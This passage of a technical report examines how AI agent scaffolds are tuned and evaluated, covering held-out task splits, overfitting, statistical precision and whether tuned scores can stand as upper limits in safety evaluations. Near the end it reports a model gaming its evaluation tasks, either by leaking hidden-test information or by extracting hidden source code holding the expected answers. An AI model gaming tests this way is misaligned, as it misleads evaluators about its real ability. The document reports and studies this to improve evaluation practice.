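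The experiments in other domains did hold tasks out. Lee and colleagues tuned a text-classification scaffold on three datasets, where it beat the best hand-designed scaffold by 7.7 points on separate test items. On nine datasets not used for tuning, it averaged 73.1%, a lead of 2.9 points. The lead may have shrunk because the new datasets left less room for improvement, so the smaller lead doesn't show how much of the 7.7 points came from over-tuning.

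For mathematics, the researchers used 250 olympiad problems to search for a better way to look up solved examples. On 200 new problems, the scaffold they chose raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points over using no examples, with gains ranging from 1.6 to 8.7 points. A standard keyword search averaged only 1.3 points less. The paper describes all five models as held out, but the researchers had used one of them to choose the scaffold.

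### A split that left no gain

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports the held-out test that was missing for coding. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, and a search system called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). The researchers turned off AHE's lookup of scaffolds that other people had tuned for the benchmark. They started from a scaffold with a single command-line tool and searched for five rounds on 45 tasks. They then chose the version to test by its score on 10 validation tasks and ran it on the remaining 34.

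| Model | Starting scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

Each score is an average of two runs, so a different result on one task in one run changes the score by about 1.4 points. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, the change was −0.3 points.

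The paper attributes this to severe overfitting, but its figures suggest that the search produced little improvement to begin with. When the researchers searched and scored on all 89 tasks, the average score for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Over-tuning can therefore explain about 2 points at most. The test could also have missed a real gain of a few points, since it had only 34 tasks and the researchers used 10 to choose among the scaffolds.

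### Several attempts for the same budget

A search that runs every task in each of five rounds has five chances to solve each one. The same paper therefore also reports what five attempts achieve without any search for a better shared scaffold. The table gives averages for the three models. In the middle column, the agent had no access to the benchmark's tests and submitted either the attempt it judged best or its last one. In the right column, the tests showed which attempts had succeeded, and a task counts as solved if any of the five did.

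| How the five attempts are used | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only, for comparison | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One shared scaffold, revised each round | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate scaffold for each task, revised after each attempt | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revising a shared scaffold did worse than plain repetition in both columns. The best version scored 69.7% on a single try, so the 79.0% comes mostly from having five tries. The comparison favours the search because it leaves out the cost of editing scaffolds.

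Searching for a better scaffold may still be worthwhile. Making five attempts at every future task costs five times as much as making one, and outside a benchmark there may be no tests to identify the successful attempt. The search only has to succeed once, as long as the scaffold it finds works on those tasks.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) looks for the same two effects across 11 models and three search systems, on mathematics, coding, creativity and agent tasks. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 settings. A large share of the improvement came from overfitting or extra computation at run time, and the rest varied widely between tasks, models and systems.

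Revising the scaffold did beat repetition in games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* also tests agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules players must discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that could rewrite their scaffold during play scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for a fixed scaffold with the same limit of 2,000 actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Part of the gain came from a written memory that the fixed scaffold lacked, since adding memory alone raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9.

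Most of the rest came from tools the agents wrote. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen and had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions. On five longer games and simulations from EdgeBench, scaffold revision raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

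These results show that tuning a scaffold to a game can help more than making repeated attempts at it. Each agent was scored on the game it had adapted to, so the results don't show whether the tuned scaffold would help in another game.

### Gains on held-out tasks

Three other studies report improvements on tasks outside the search. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into about 71 for the search and 18 for the final test. Its system stores past successes and failures, and adjusts the scaffold for each new task by looking up similar past tasks. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of held-out tasks solved rose from 0.722 to 0.806. One version reached 0.833 on the held-out tasks during the search, but the paper reports the version chosen by validation, which avoids some inflation of the score.

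On 18 tasks, a gain of 0.084 is about one and a half tasks, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The same scaffold also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of six other models by about 10 points on average, without a new search. On six other benchmarks, scores rose by 3 to 6 points on three, barely changed on a legal one, and stayed the same on two where they were already perfect or nearly so. The 6-point gain, on SWE-bench Pro, is what one extra success in 17 tasks would produce.

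*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds to existing search systems by letting the proposer try a draft edit on a few tasks before submitting it, and revise its own prompts and tools between rounds. Wang, Ge and colleagues used a stricter design. They searched on 110 Python software repair tasks, validated on 50 more, and tested on 108 Python tasks from a later monthly release. A second test used 107 tasks from a still later release, most of them in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript.

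| Scaffold | Later Python tasks | Newer tasks in five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Tuned by Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 28.7% |
| Tuned by Meta-Harness with VERSE | 42.3% | 37.7% |

Meta-Harness alone gained 5.2 points on Python tasks but only 1.2 on the newer ones, while Meta-Harness with VERSE kept its gain. VERSE also improved three other search systems. On the newer tasks, all four systems with VERSE beat the starting scaffold, two by 10.3 points and two by 2.8.

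However, Wang and colleagues ran only one search per combination, and searches seem to vary a lot. When they stopped the proposer from revising its own tools, the Meta-Harness version fell from 42.3% to 34.6% on Python tasks, but the version built on another system rose from 34.9% to 40.1%. The average gain is therefore more reliable than any single gain.

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) held out whole benchmarks. They ran each agent three times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and compared its successful and failed runs on the same task. A model used these comparisons to write short pieces of advice, each with a trigger that determines when the agent sees it. The researchers then froze the scaffold and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from projects they had not used for tuning.

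They tested three models, each with two starting scaffolds, on both benchmarks. All 12 scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The two best results were 76.4% on DeepSWE, up from 73.2%, and 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 89.9%. The 95% confidence intervals for these two gains both include zero (−2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4 points). The 12 gains together are stronger evidence than either of these gains alone, but weaker than 12 independent gains would be, because the agents attempted the same two sets of tasks.

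### How far the gains reach

The clearest test of how gains vary with task similarity comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Final Scores*, a study of AI research agents by the Chinese company Meituan. They tuned a scaffold for the model LongCat-2.0 over four rounds, using only three tasks on making software run faster or more efficiently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. With GPT-5.5 in place of LongCat-2.0, the gain was 0.03. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task, such as puzzles and model development.

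*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched much more broadly for ways to cut costs without losing ability, using 535 environments and 152 proposed directions. It kept four changes, and their savings transferred to new tasks more reliably than the agent's ability did. On the 51 public tasks of EdgeBench, which the search had not used, the combined scaffold cut the cost by 33% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did the same with Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the search. The average score fell slightly with both models, from 44.8 to about 42. On Terminal-Bench 4, the cost fell by 26%, but the agent solved 15 tasks instead of 18.

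Liu and colleagues also report a "performance" version that scored 47.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.5 with Claude Opus 5, both above the original scaffold. For each model, they picked whichever of the four changes scored highest on EdgeBench itself, and the best change differed between the two models. This selection somewhat inflates both scores, even though the search had kept EdgeBench separate.

The table compares what each study held out. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

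| Study | Tasks used in the search | What was held out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, coding | 89 | Nothing | 1.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, text classification | Three datasets | Nine other datasets | 2.9 over the best earlier scaffold |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | 45, plus 10 for validation | 34 tasks from the same benchmark | 1.2, 0 and −1.4 |
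| Huang and colleagues | About 71 | 18 tasks from the same benchmark | 8.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, with Meta-Harness | 110, plus 50 for validation | Two later releases, one of them mostly in other languages | 8.3 and 10.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | 100 | Two other benchmarks | 1.1 to 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | Similar tasks, another model, unrelated tasks | 0.06, 0.03 and none clear, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
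| Liu and colleagues | 535 | Another benchmark, and another model | Costs a third lower, scores 2.5 to 2.8 lower |

Gains shrink with distance within the LongCat study, but not across the whole table. The studies differ in their models, starting scaffolds and search methods, so comparing rows gives little evidence about the effect of distance.

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also fail to expose shortcuts, because a search can find ones that work across the whole benchmark (*Bad Genius*, 2026). LangChain's time warnings might be a mild example, since they could help on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench and still be useless elsewhere. *Bad Genius* proposes also running the frozen scaffold on altered but still valid versions of the tasks.

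### Which changes carry over

Scaffold changes differ in whether they tell the agent what to check or what to do. Xia and colleagues replaced each piece of advice in their finished scaffold with a fixed correction on the same subject and with the same timing. The score on DeepSWE fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the 73.2% of their starting scaffold. In another example, a draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures that the agent's own change had caused, because in one successful run the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone.

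In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, many of the proposer's edits recorded specific details, such as which version of a program to install or facts about a particular dataset. These edits were especially common where each task had its own scaffold. In the paper's words, most edits "memorize fixes rather than distilling strategies". The shared scaffold also acquired sensible general rules, such as copying fragile files before changing them, but these didn't raise the held-out scores either. The researchers suggest that a capable agent would work out much of this for itself, and that the remaining failures came from the model's limits.

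A change can also make the agent fail tasks it used to solve. Xia and colleagues gave four search systems the same model, starting scaffold and source tasks, and compared runs on DeepSWE before and after tuning.

| Search system | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% of runs | 16.8% of runs | −4.1 points |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 |
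| RRSI | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 |

All four repaired about the same share of tasks, so the difference in their results comes mostly from the tasks they broke. Some of these changes are ordinary run-to-run variation. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for its search but lost points on the new benchmark.

Breakage matters more when the agent is already good. If it solves a share p of tasks, and a change repairs a share r of its failures and breaks a share q of its successes, then:

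net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

At p = 0.73, a change that repairs half of the failures helps overall if it breaks fewer than about 18% of the successes. At p = 0.9, the limit is under 6%. A scaffold edit that improves a weak agent can therefore make a strong one worse, even if it repairs the same share of failures in both.

Proposers are poor at predicting either effect. In the 18 searches Wang and colleagues analysed, only one in ten of the tasks an edit was supposed to fix passed in the next round. Half of all changes in outcome did not hold on a second run. Counting only those that did, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. Proposers that could revise their own tools learned to include tasks the agent already solved in their trial runs. They did this in 34 of 81 runs, compared with 2 of 89 for the other proposers. This may be one reason their scaffolds scored higher than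 those from the original search systems in every comparison.

More source tasks probably help too. Xia and colleagues' scaffolds lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points when built from 25 and 50 tasks, but raised it by 1.2 and 3.2 points when built from 75 and 100. The three smaller searches used slightly different settings, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole trend. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) aims for variety as well as number, drawing every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks so that an edit has to suit them all. *HarnessCompass* (2026) instead restricts the proposer to edits that don't depend on any particular task.

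This restriction may not be enough to make a scaffold help on very different tasks. The rules in the LongCat study named no task. Under them, the agent had to find out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalled, and save the best version so far. The rules still brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of work, perhaps because they had been chosen based on three tasks of one kind.

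## How should the tasks be divided?

Researchers who tune agent scaffolds do not agree on how many tasks to hold out. Of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, Huang and colleagues kept about 18 for the final test, while *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* kept 34. The most specific official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommends three sets with no items in common:

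- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, on which evaluators experiment by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, on which they revise prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30% of the items, which they run only after tuning and don't look at before then.

A suite of 100 tasks might therefore have 3 exploratory tasks, 72 for tuning and 25 for the reported score.

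The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. It adds in a footnote that what typically matters is the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set, so an evaluator with a very large number of items does not need to tune on 70% to 80% of them. Absolute size matters for the evaluation set too, because the precision of a score depends on the number of tasks behind it rather than their share of the suite.

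The scheme has no separate validation set, so evaluators who want one for choosing among finished configurations have to take it out of the tuning set. The Network suggests also using the exploratory items to check whether a provider is serving a degraded version of the model, by comparing the model's results on them with published scores. With five items, the standard error can be as high as 22 points, so this comparison would reveal only severe degradation.

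### UK AISI's checklist and NIST's draft

The Network refers evaluators to two other bodies for more detail on elicitation. One is UK AISI, which tells researchers in its checklist to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. It also tells them to avoid data leakage and properly handle distribution shift, which occurs when the test tasks differ in kind from the tasks used for tuning. The public summary of the checklist contains no recommended proportions for dividing the tasks.

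It is hard to avoid both leakage and distribution shift. If the development and held-out tasks are very similar, a fix that works on one set will probably work on the other, even if it is useless elsewhere. If they are very different, the evaluators may tune the agent for the wrong kind of work.

The other body is NIST, whose *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. The Network's July guidance still links to that first draft.

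In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI describes the Network's guidance as a complement to NIST's and expects the next round of work to focus particularly on agents. The 70% to 80% figure was therefore advice for question-and-answer benchmarks, which often have hundreds or thousands of items, while agent suites are usually much smaller.

### What 25 held-out tasks can show

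With 25 held-out tasks, the standard error is 10 percentage points when the agent solves about half of them, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Even an agent that solves none of the 25 could have a true success rate of up to about 11%.

For the invented team with 100 tasks, this is a serious problem. Its score of 58% on the tasks it tuned on was about 8 points too high, and any score on 100 tasks has a sampling error of about 5 points. Together these give a typical error of √(8² + 5²), or 9.4 points. If the team had set 25 tasks aside and reported the score on those, the typical error would have been 10 points, so the held-out score would have been no more accurate than the inflated one.

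The clean score still has two advantages. The team can state its margin of error, but can't measure the 8 points of inflation without held-out tasks. Errors in clean scores also cancel out over many evaluations, while inflation always raises the score. But a score that could be 20 points off in either direction is little help to someone deciding about this one model.

Gains are just as hard to measure. Suppose the final configuration is truly 10 points better than the first prompt, and their results differ on 20% of tasks. The measured gain on 25 tasks then has a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.10²)/25), or 8.7 points. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain, the team would need about 150 held-out tasks. The Network recommends this sort of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of items.

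The team could also move tasks from tuning to the held-out set. The table uses the earlier worked example of ten configurations. Their true quality varies by 3 points, and their scores on 100 tasks each have a separate error of 5 points.

| Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks | True advantage of the chosen configuration | Standard error of the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 2.1 points | 10.0 points |
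| 50 | 50 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

An even split lowers real quality by 0.3 points but makes the reported score much more precise. On these figures, the Network's default leaves too few tasks for reporting when the suite has only 100. However, the calculation covers only the choice among finished configurations, and a larger tuning set also reveals more kinds of failure for the team to fix. That may be why Xia and colleagues' scaffolds helped on a new benchmark only when they were built from 75 or more tasks.

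### Getting a more precise score

The cheapest improvement is to run the frozen configuration several times on each held-out task and report the average. In the worked example, 9/25 of the error variance came from the choice of tasks and the rest from run-to-run noise. With the same proportions, five runs on each of 25 tasks would lower the standard error from 10 points to 7, but no number of runs could lower it below 6.

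A team needs 400 tasks to get a standard error of 5 points while holding out only a quarter of the suite. Few groups have the resources to write 400 agent tasks, so most need some other source of held-out results.

With **repeated splits**, every task is used for both tuning and testing. The team divides 100 tasks into five groups of 20, tunes on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. This gives 100 held-out results and a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat more because the five searches share most of their tasks. The statistical method SIREN also uses repeated splits. They suit automatic optimisers because a program can start each search from scratch, whereas people will remember the 80 tasks they read in the previous round. The average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration, since the five searches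 will probably end with five different configurations.

**A development set from other sources** lets the team report results on the whole suite. Xia and colleagues, for example, tuned on one benchmark and tested on two others. The danger is distribution shift. In the LongCat study, tuning brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of work. Keeping a few exploratory tasks from the target suite would at least let the team check that its tools work there. The team should also check that the two sources don't overlap, because benchmark builders often borrow one another's tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, recommends that builders acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets.

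Holding out **later task releases** leaves all existing tasks available for development and reduces contamination. Wang and colleagues tested their coding scaffolds on two later monthly releases. But new releases can differ in difficulty or subject, so the team must also run its starting configuration on them.

**A private reserve** is a held-out set that an independent body keeps secret. One example is AITE, a programme NIST launched in 2026 to test submitted models on blind datasets. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, anyone whose model meets the technical requirements can take part, but NIST warned against overinterpreting early results because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders find it harder to scrutinise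 an evaluation whose methods, code and data are private. As a compromise, NIST's advice on cheating by agents suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding out the rest.

### METR's fresh tasks in 2024

A team that has already used its task suite for development can test on new tasks instead. In an early agent study from March 2024, METR examined how much a model's abilities could grow through work done after training. It had used its existing task suite while improving its scaffold, so it tested on "a grab bag of new tasks" to avoid overfitting, according to METR's *Resources*.

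The new set had 195 tasks in 12 families, some written by METR and others from public benchmarks. METR left out some candidate tasks because its staff had already used them in development. It then compared successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, and successive scaffolds around the same version of GPT-4.

OpenAI's own training after the base model raised the success rate from 5% to 30% (a gain of 26 points before rounding, according to METR). METR raised it from 30% to 38% with better tools, revised prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions. The second gain was not statistically significant, because the 30% and 38% scores each had a margin of 6 points either way. So 195 clean tasks were too few to establish a gain of 8 points, and a team with 25 tasks would have had almost no chance of establishing it.

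The fresh tasks were also not fully independent of the agents. For some task families, METR first ran an agent on a few tasks and included the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. Nobody tuned a scaffold on these results, but METR notes that choosing tasks of suitable difficulty may have exaggerated the differences between agents. A held-out set can therefore be unrepresentative of the tasks evaluators care about, even when it is free of over-tuning.

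### How splits leak

Many suites contain several variants of one task, such as the same web form with different fields. Suppose 100 tasks consist of 20 families with five variants each. If the team picks 25 tasks at random for the held-out set, about 15 of the 20 families will have variants in both the development and held-out sets. A fix that suits one family will then raise the held-out score too, and the team will mistake it for a general improvement.

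A shared codebase has much the same effect. If 10 repair tasks come from one software project, a note on how to run that project's tests may help with all 10 and with nothing else. The same goes for questions about one document or one long conversation. A random split is fine if the agent will keep working on the same project or document, because new tasks would share those features, but the score will be too high as a measure of how the agent does on projects it hasn't seen.

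People can also carry information from the held-out tasks into tuning, even when the split is clean. The Network tells evaluators not to look at the evaluation set during tuning, but it also advises them to inspect a benchmark's items before choosing it and to read transcripts when debugging. NIST likewise recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, such as looking up solutions online. Someone therefore has to read the held-out tasks. This should be a colleague who takes no part in tuning and reports only which tasks are faulty. METR has separate rules for repairing faults during the test.

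A program that revises scaffolds must not have access to the held-out tasks either. If it can open the folder that contains them, keeping them from the human team achieves little.

### Splitting by family and difficulty

To prevent most of these leaks, a team can assign whole families to one side or the other:

1. Put all tasks that share a template, codebase, source document or dataset into one family.
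2. Estimate each family's difficulty without running the model under test. The time an expert needs is a good measure, and METR has such an estimate for every task in its suite.
3. Sort the families into a few bands of difficulty, and draw whole families at random from each band for the held-out set.
4. Record which tasks went where and why, as the Network asks of evaluators who make their own splits.

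Balancing the held-out set by difficulty makes its score more precise. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the easier half of a suite and 20% of the harder half. If 25 held-out tasks are drawn at random, the standard error is 10 points, partly because the draw may contain too many easy or hard tasks. If the held-out set has easy and hard tasks in the same proportions as the suite, the standard error falls to about 8 points.

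Keeping families whole has the opposite effect, since an agent that solves one variant will often solve the others. If tasks come in families of m and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, n tasks are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. With five families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 25 held-out tasks are equivalent to about 8 independent tasks, and the standard error is 17 points. Twelve families of two would be equivalent to 16 independent tasks, with a standard error of 12.5 points. A team writing new held-out tasks should therefore write many families with few variants each.

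The loss of precision does not justify returning to a random split. A random split's score would seem more precise only because most held-out tasks would have close relatives in the tuning set, and it would provide little evidence about performance on new families.

### Vestrum and very small sets

Some agent tasks take hundreds of steps, so researchers may have only a few of them. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) tuned scaffolds using one to ten such tasks in each of five settings, and froze the configuration before the test. For their coding experiment, they divided 19 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 Hard into 7 for development, 4 for validation and 8 for the test.

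With so few development tasks, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy facts about them into the scaffold. Vestrum therefore filters every proposed change before running it. A program rejects names, file paths and constants specific to one task, and a model checks whether the change addresses a general type of failure. In another setting, labelling cells in tissue samples, the reviewing model rejected 5 of 19 proposals. The researchers did not test Vestrum with only the filter switched off, so the filter's contribution to the results is unclear.

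Neither the original scaffold (Claude Code) nor the tuned version fully solved any of the eight test tasks. The researchers instead counted how many of the tasks' 150 automatic checks the agent passed. The average over two runs was 95.5 (63.7%) with the original scaffold and 105.5 (70.3%) with the tuned version. The number of checks makes this gain look more precise than it is, because checks on one task tend to pass or fail together. Four tasks improved and four stayed the same. If each of the four changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all four would have been improvements one time in 16. The result is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to establish that the tuned version is better.

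The cell-labelling setting had a leak that the filter couldn't stop. Parashar and colleagues used two tissue sections for development and four for the test, but all six came from a single slide, and one bioinformatician's procedure supplied the reference labels. Agreement with those labels rose by 15.7 points on the development sections and 10.3 on the test sections, so about a third of the gain failed to carry over even within one slide. The rest may partly reflect that bioinformatician's habits or features of that tissue, and the researchers list the shared slide as a limitation.

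A third setting, UltraHorizon, uses simulated environments whose rules the agent has to discover. The researchers meant to develop on all three kinds of environment but accidentally left out two. Half of the test episodes therefore came from kinds the search had never tried, which made the test harder than planned and more informative. The average score rose from 47.6 to 59.8 out of 100. Each test used 126 episodes, but the same set of rules kept recurring, so the researchers did not treat the episodes as independent when judging significance.

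### When to retire a held-out set

*Glossary*, a list of definitions for people who classify documents with machine learning, defines a test set as data that researchers use only once. This rule is easy to follow when researchers can freely generate new tasks. For validation on UltraHorizon, Vestrum generated a new episode for each comparison and never reused it. Across 21 episodes and 54 proposals, it returned only the decision and the average score to the search.

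The rule is hard to follow for hand-written tasks. Some tasks in METR's suite take experienced people up to a week, and a team can't write a new set after every look. How many times a team can look at a set before needing to replace it depends on what the team sees and what it does next.

A team can reuse held-out tasks without inflating any score if it only reports each result and doesn't let the results influence the next configuration. For example, an institute can run a frozen configuration for each new model on the same tasks. Picking the best of several scores does cause inflation. For four equally good configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is about half a standard error, which is 5 points on 25 tasks and 1.3 points on 400. A sensible limit might be to retire a set once such choices have added half a standard error, so choosing among four similar configurations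 would reach the limit.

Revising a configuration after seeing a held-out score is riskier. A team that sees one total score on 25 tasks would need about 165 more tasks to keep the same guarantee for the revised configuration, using the worst-case estimate of 35 extra tasks per bit. A single revision after seeing only a total will normally do far less harm than the worst case, but the team has no proof of this with so few tasks.

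If someone who tunes the agent reads held-out transcripts, the team should immediately move those tasks to the development set, regardless of the number of looks. It should do the same if the tasks or their solutions become public, since later models may train on them. The team should also replace a set when the leading models solve nearly all of its tasks and their scores no longer differ much.

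The team can keep old and new scores comparable by running one frozen configuration on the outgoing set and its replacement. If it scores 50% on the old tasks and 42% on the new ones, the new tasks are probably harder, although two sets of 25 tasks could differ by 8 points by chance. Replacing a few families at a time avoids a sudden break in the scores and lets the team use the remaining tasks to tell whether a change comes from the agent or from the new tasks.

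## Is tuning on the test tasks wrong when the aim is a model's upper limit?

Held-out tasks are useful to an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do on tasks that nobody has tuned it for. A safety evaluator may want to know something else. If a criminal might spend a month getting a model to break into one particular system, how a fixed configuration does on unfamiliar systems may matter less than what a month's work on that system could achieve. A score can therefore answer either of two questions:

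- How well will this configuration do on new tasks of the same kind?
- How well could a determined user get the model to do on these very tasks?

A held-out score answers the first question, but a score tuned on the test tasks usually doesn't answer the second. The invented team's agent scored 58% on its 100 development tasks, averaged 54% when the team reran it on them, and scored 50% on new tasks. Suppose the final configuration always solves 30 of the development tasks, never solves 22, and solves each of the other 48 half the time.

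| What the user can do | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the frozen configuration once on each new task | 50% |
| Tune on the original tasks, then make one attempt at each | 54% |
| Tune on the original tasks, then make five attempts at each and recognise a success | 76.5% |

The 58% that the team was going to report is too high for the first two users and much too low for the third. None of these figures is an upper limit, because a genuine success shows that the model can do at least that much, and somebody with a better scaffold might get it to do more. To present a tuned score as an upper limit, the evaluator also has to argue that nobody relevant would do better.

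### The argument from unequal errors

The case for accepting tuned scores has two premises. The first is that missing a danger is worse than overstating one, because a developer who misses it may release a model without the safeguards it needs. The second is that a real user would also iterate on their target. ARC Evals, now METR, points out in its 2024 guidelines that people may fine-tune a stolen or openly released model, and that users of a widely deployed one may try many approaches. If users do iterate this way, tuning on the test tasks imitates the threat more closely than a strict held-out test, which simulates an attacker who never learns from a failure.

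The first premise is plausible, but an evaluator can be as cautious as the stakes warrant while using an unbiased score. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the evaluator should recommend precautions whenever the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is nine times as harmful, that threshold is 10%. Suppose an agent is dangerous if its true success rate is above 60%, and it scores 50% on held-out tasks. With 25 tasks and no other information, the chance that the true rate is above 60% is about 16%, so the evaluator should recommend precautions. With 100 tasks, the chance is about 2%, and precautions aren't warranted.

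Selection inflation also makes the estimate more cautious, but by an amount that depends on the tasks and configurations rather than on the stakes. A team that wants a 10-point safety margin should add 10 points to its estimate and report the adjustment.

Inflated scores can even cause evaluators to miss a dangerous gain in capability. Suppose they spent months tuning an old model to 58% on the test tasks and have only a few days with its successor, which reaches 55%. The new model will look no more capable than the old one, even if it would do better on new tasks.

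### What the user learns from a failure

The second premise depends on whether the user gets the same feedback as the evaluator. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that attackers often do. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, and the possible profit may pay for many attempts. But some targets are affected by earlier attempts, for example when an account locks after several failures. An attacker can retry freely only on a target that can be reset or copied. On other targets, the attacker has to improve the agent elsewhere and then try once.

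Wei and colleagues tested both situations with 90 tasks from a security competition for school students, using 54 for development and 36 for testing. To represent the attacker with one chance, they improved the agent on the development tasks and measured its success on one attempt at each test task. To represent the attacker who can retry, they also allowed repeated attempts at the test tasks, including some where the model rewrote its prompt after each failure. Success rose by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, with less than $36 of computing. Rewriting the prompt helped more than simply trying again.

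So a held-out score is the right measure for an attacker with one chance, and results tuned on the target are right for one who can retry. The measure for the retrying attacker counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which differs from the score of one tuned configuration. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and steps until success stops improving, and that they show it has stopped. An evaluator who did this would estimate the retrying attacker's success better than the invented team's 58% does.

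The advantage shrinks if the user can't recognise a success. In the scaffold experiments on Terminal-Bench, the success rate from five independent attempts was about 10 points lower when the agent had to choose among them without tests. An evaluator who tunes with hidden tests may therefore be simulating a user with more information than any real user has.

Some successes also depend on flaws in the test that no real target would share. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. On one task, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

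| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. An evaluator who accepted every success out of caution would have reported a horizon more than 20 times as long as the standard method gives. A security evaluator might want to record a model's skill at finding hidden tests, but these tasks were built to measure a different skill. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may be selecting for cheating without noticing.

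### False alarms and other tasks

False alarms can do harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has added corresponding safeguards. If an inflated score put a model in such a category by mistake, the developer would pay for unnecessary safeguards, and people with legitimate work might find the model less useful. Repeated false alarms would also give developers a reason to discount later warnings. These harms may well be smaller than the harm from a missed danger, but the evaluator has to weigh them.

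It is also unclear what a score tuned on one suite implies about performance outside it, and the score is often too generous. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because agents have rarely done as well in messier settings. That judgement rests on experience with earlier agents, so tuning harder on the benchmark would not make it more reliable.

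Tuning on one set of tasks can also lead an evaluator to underestimate a model's limit on other tasks. When Meta-Harness tuned a scaffold on one set of programming tasks, the agent did worse on another benchmark than it had with the original scaffold, so its score with the tuned scaffold was below the model's limit on that benchmark.

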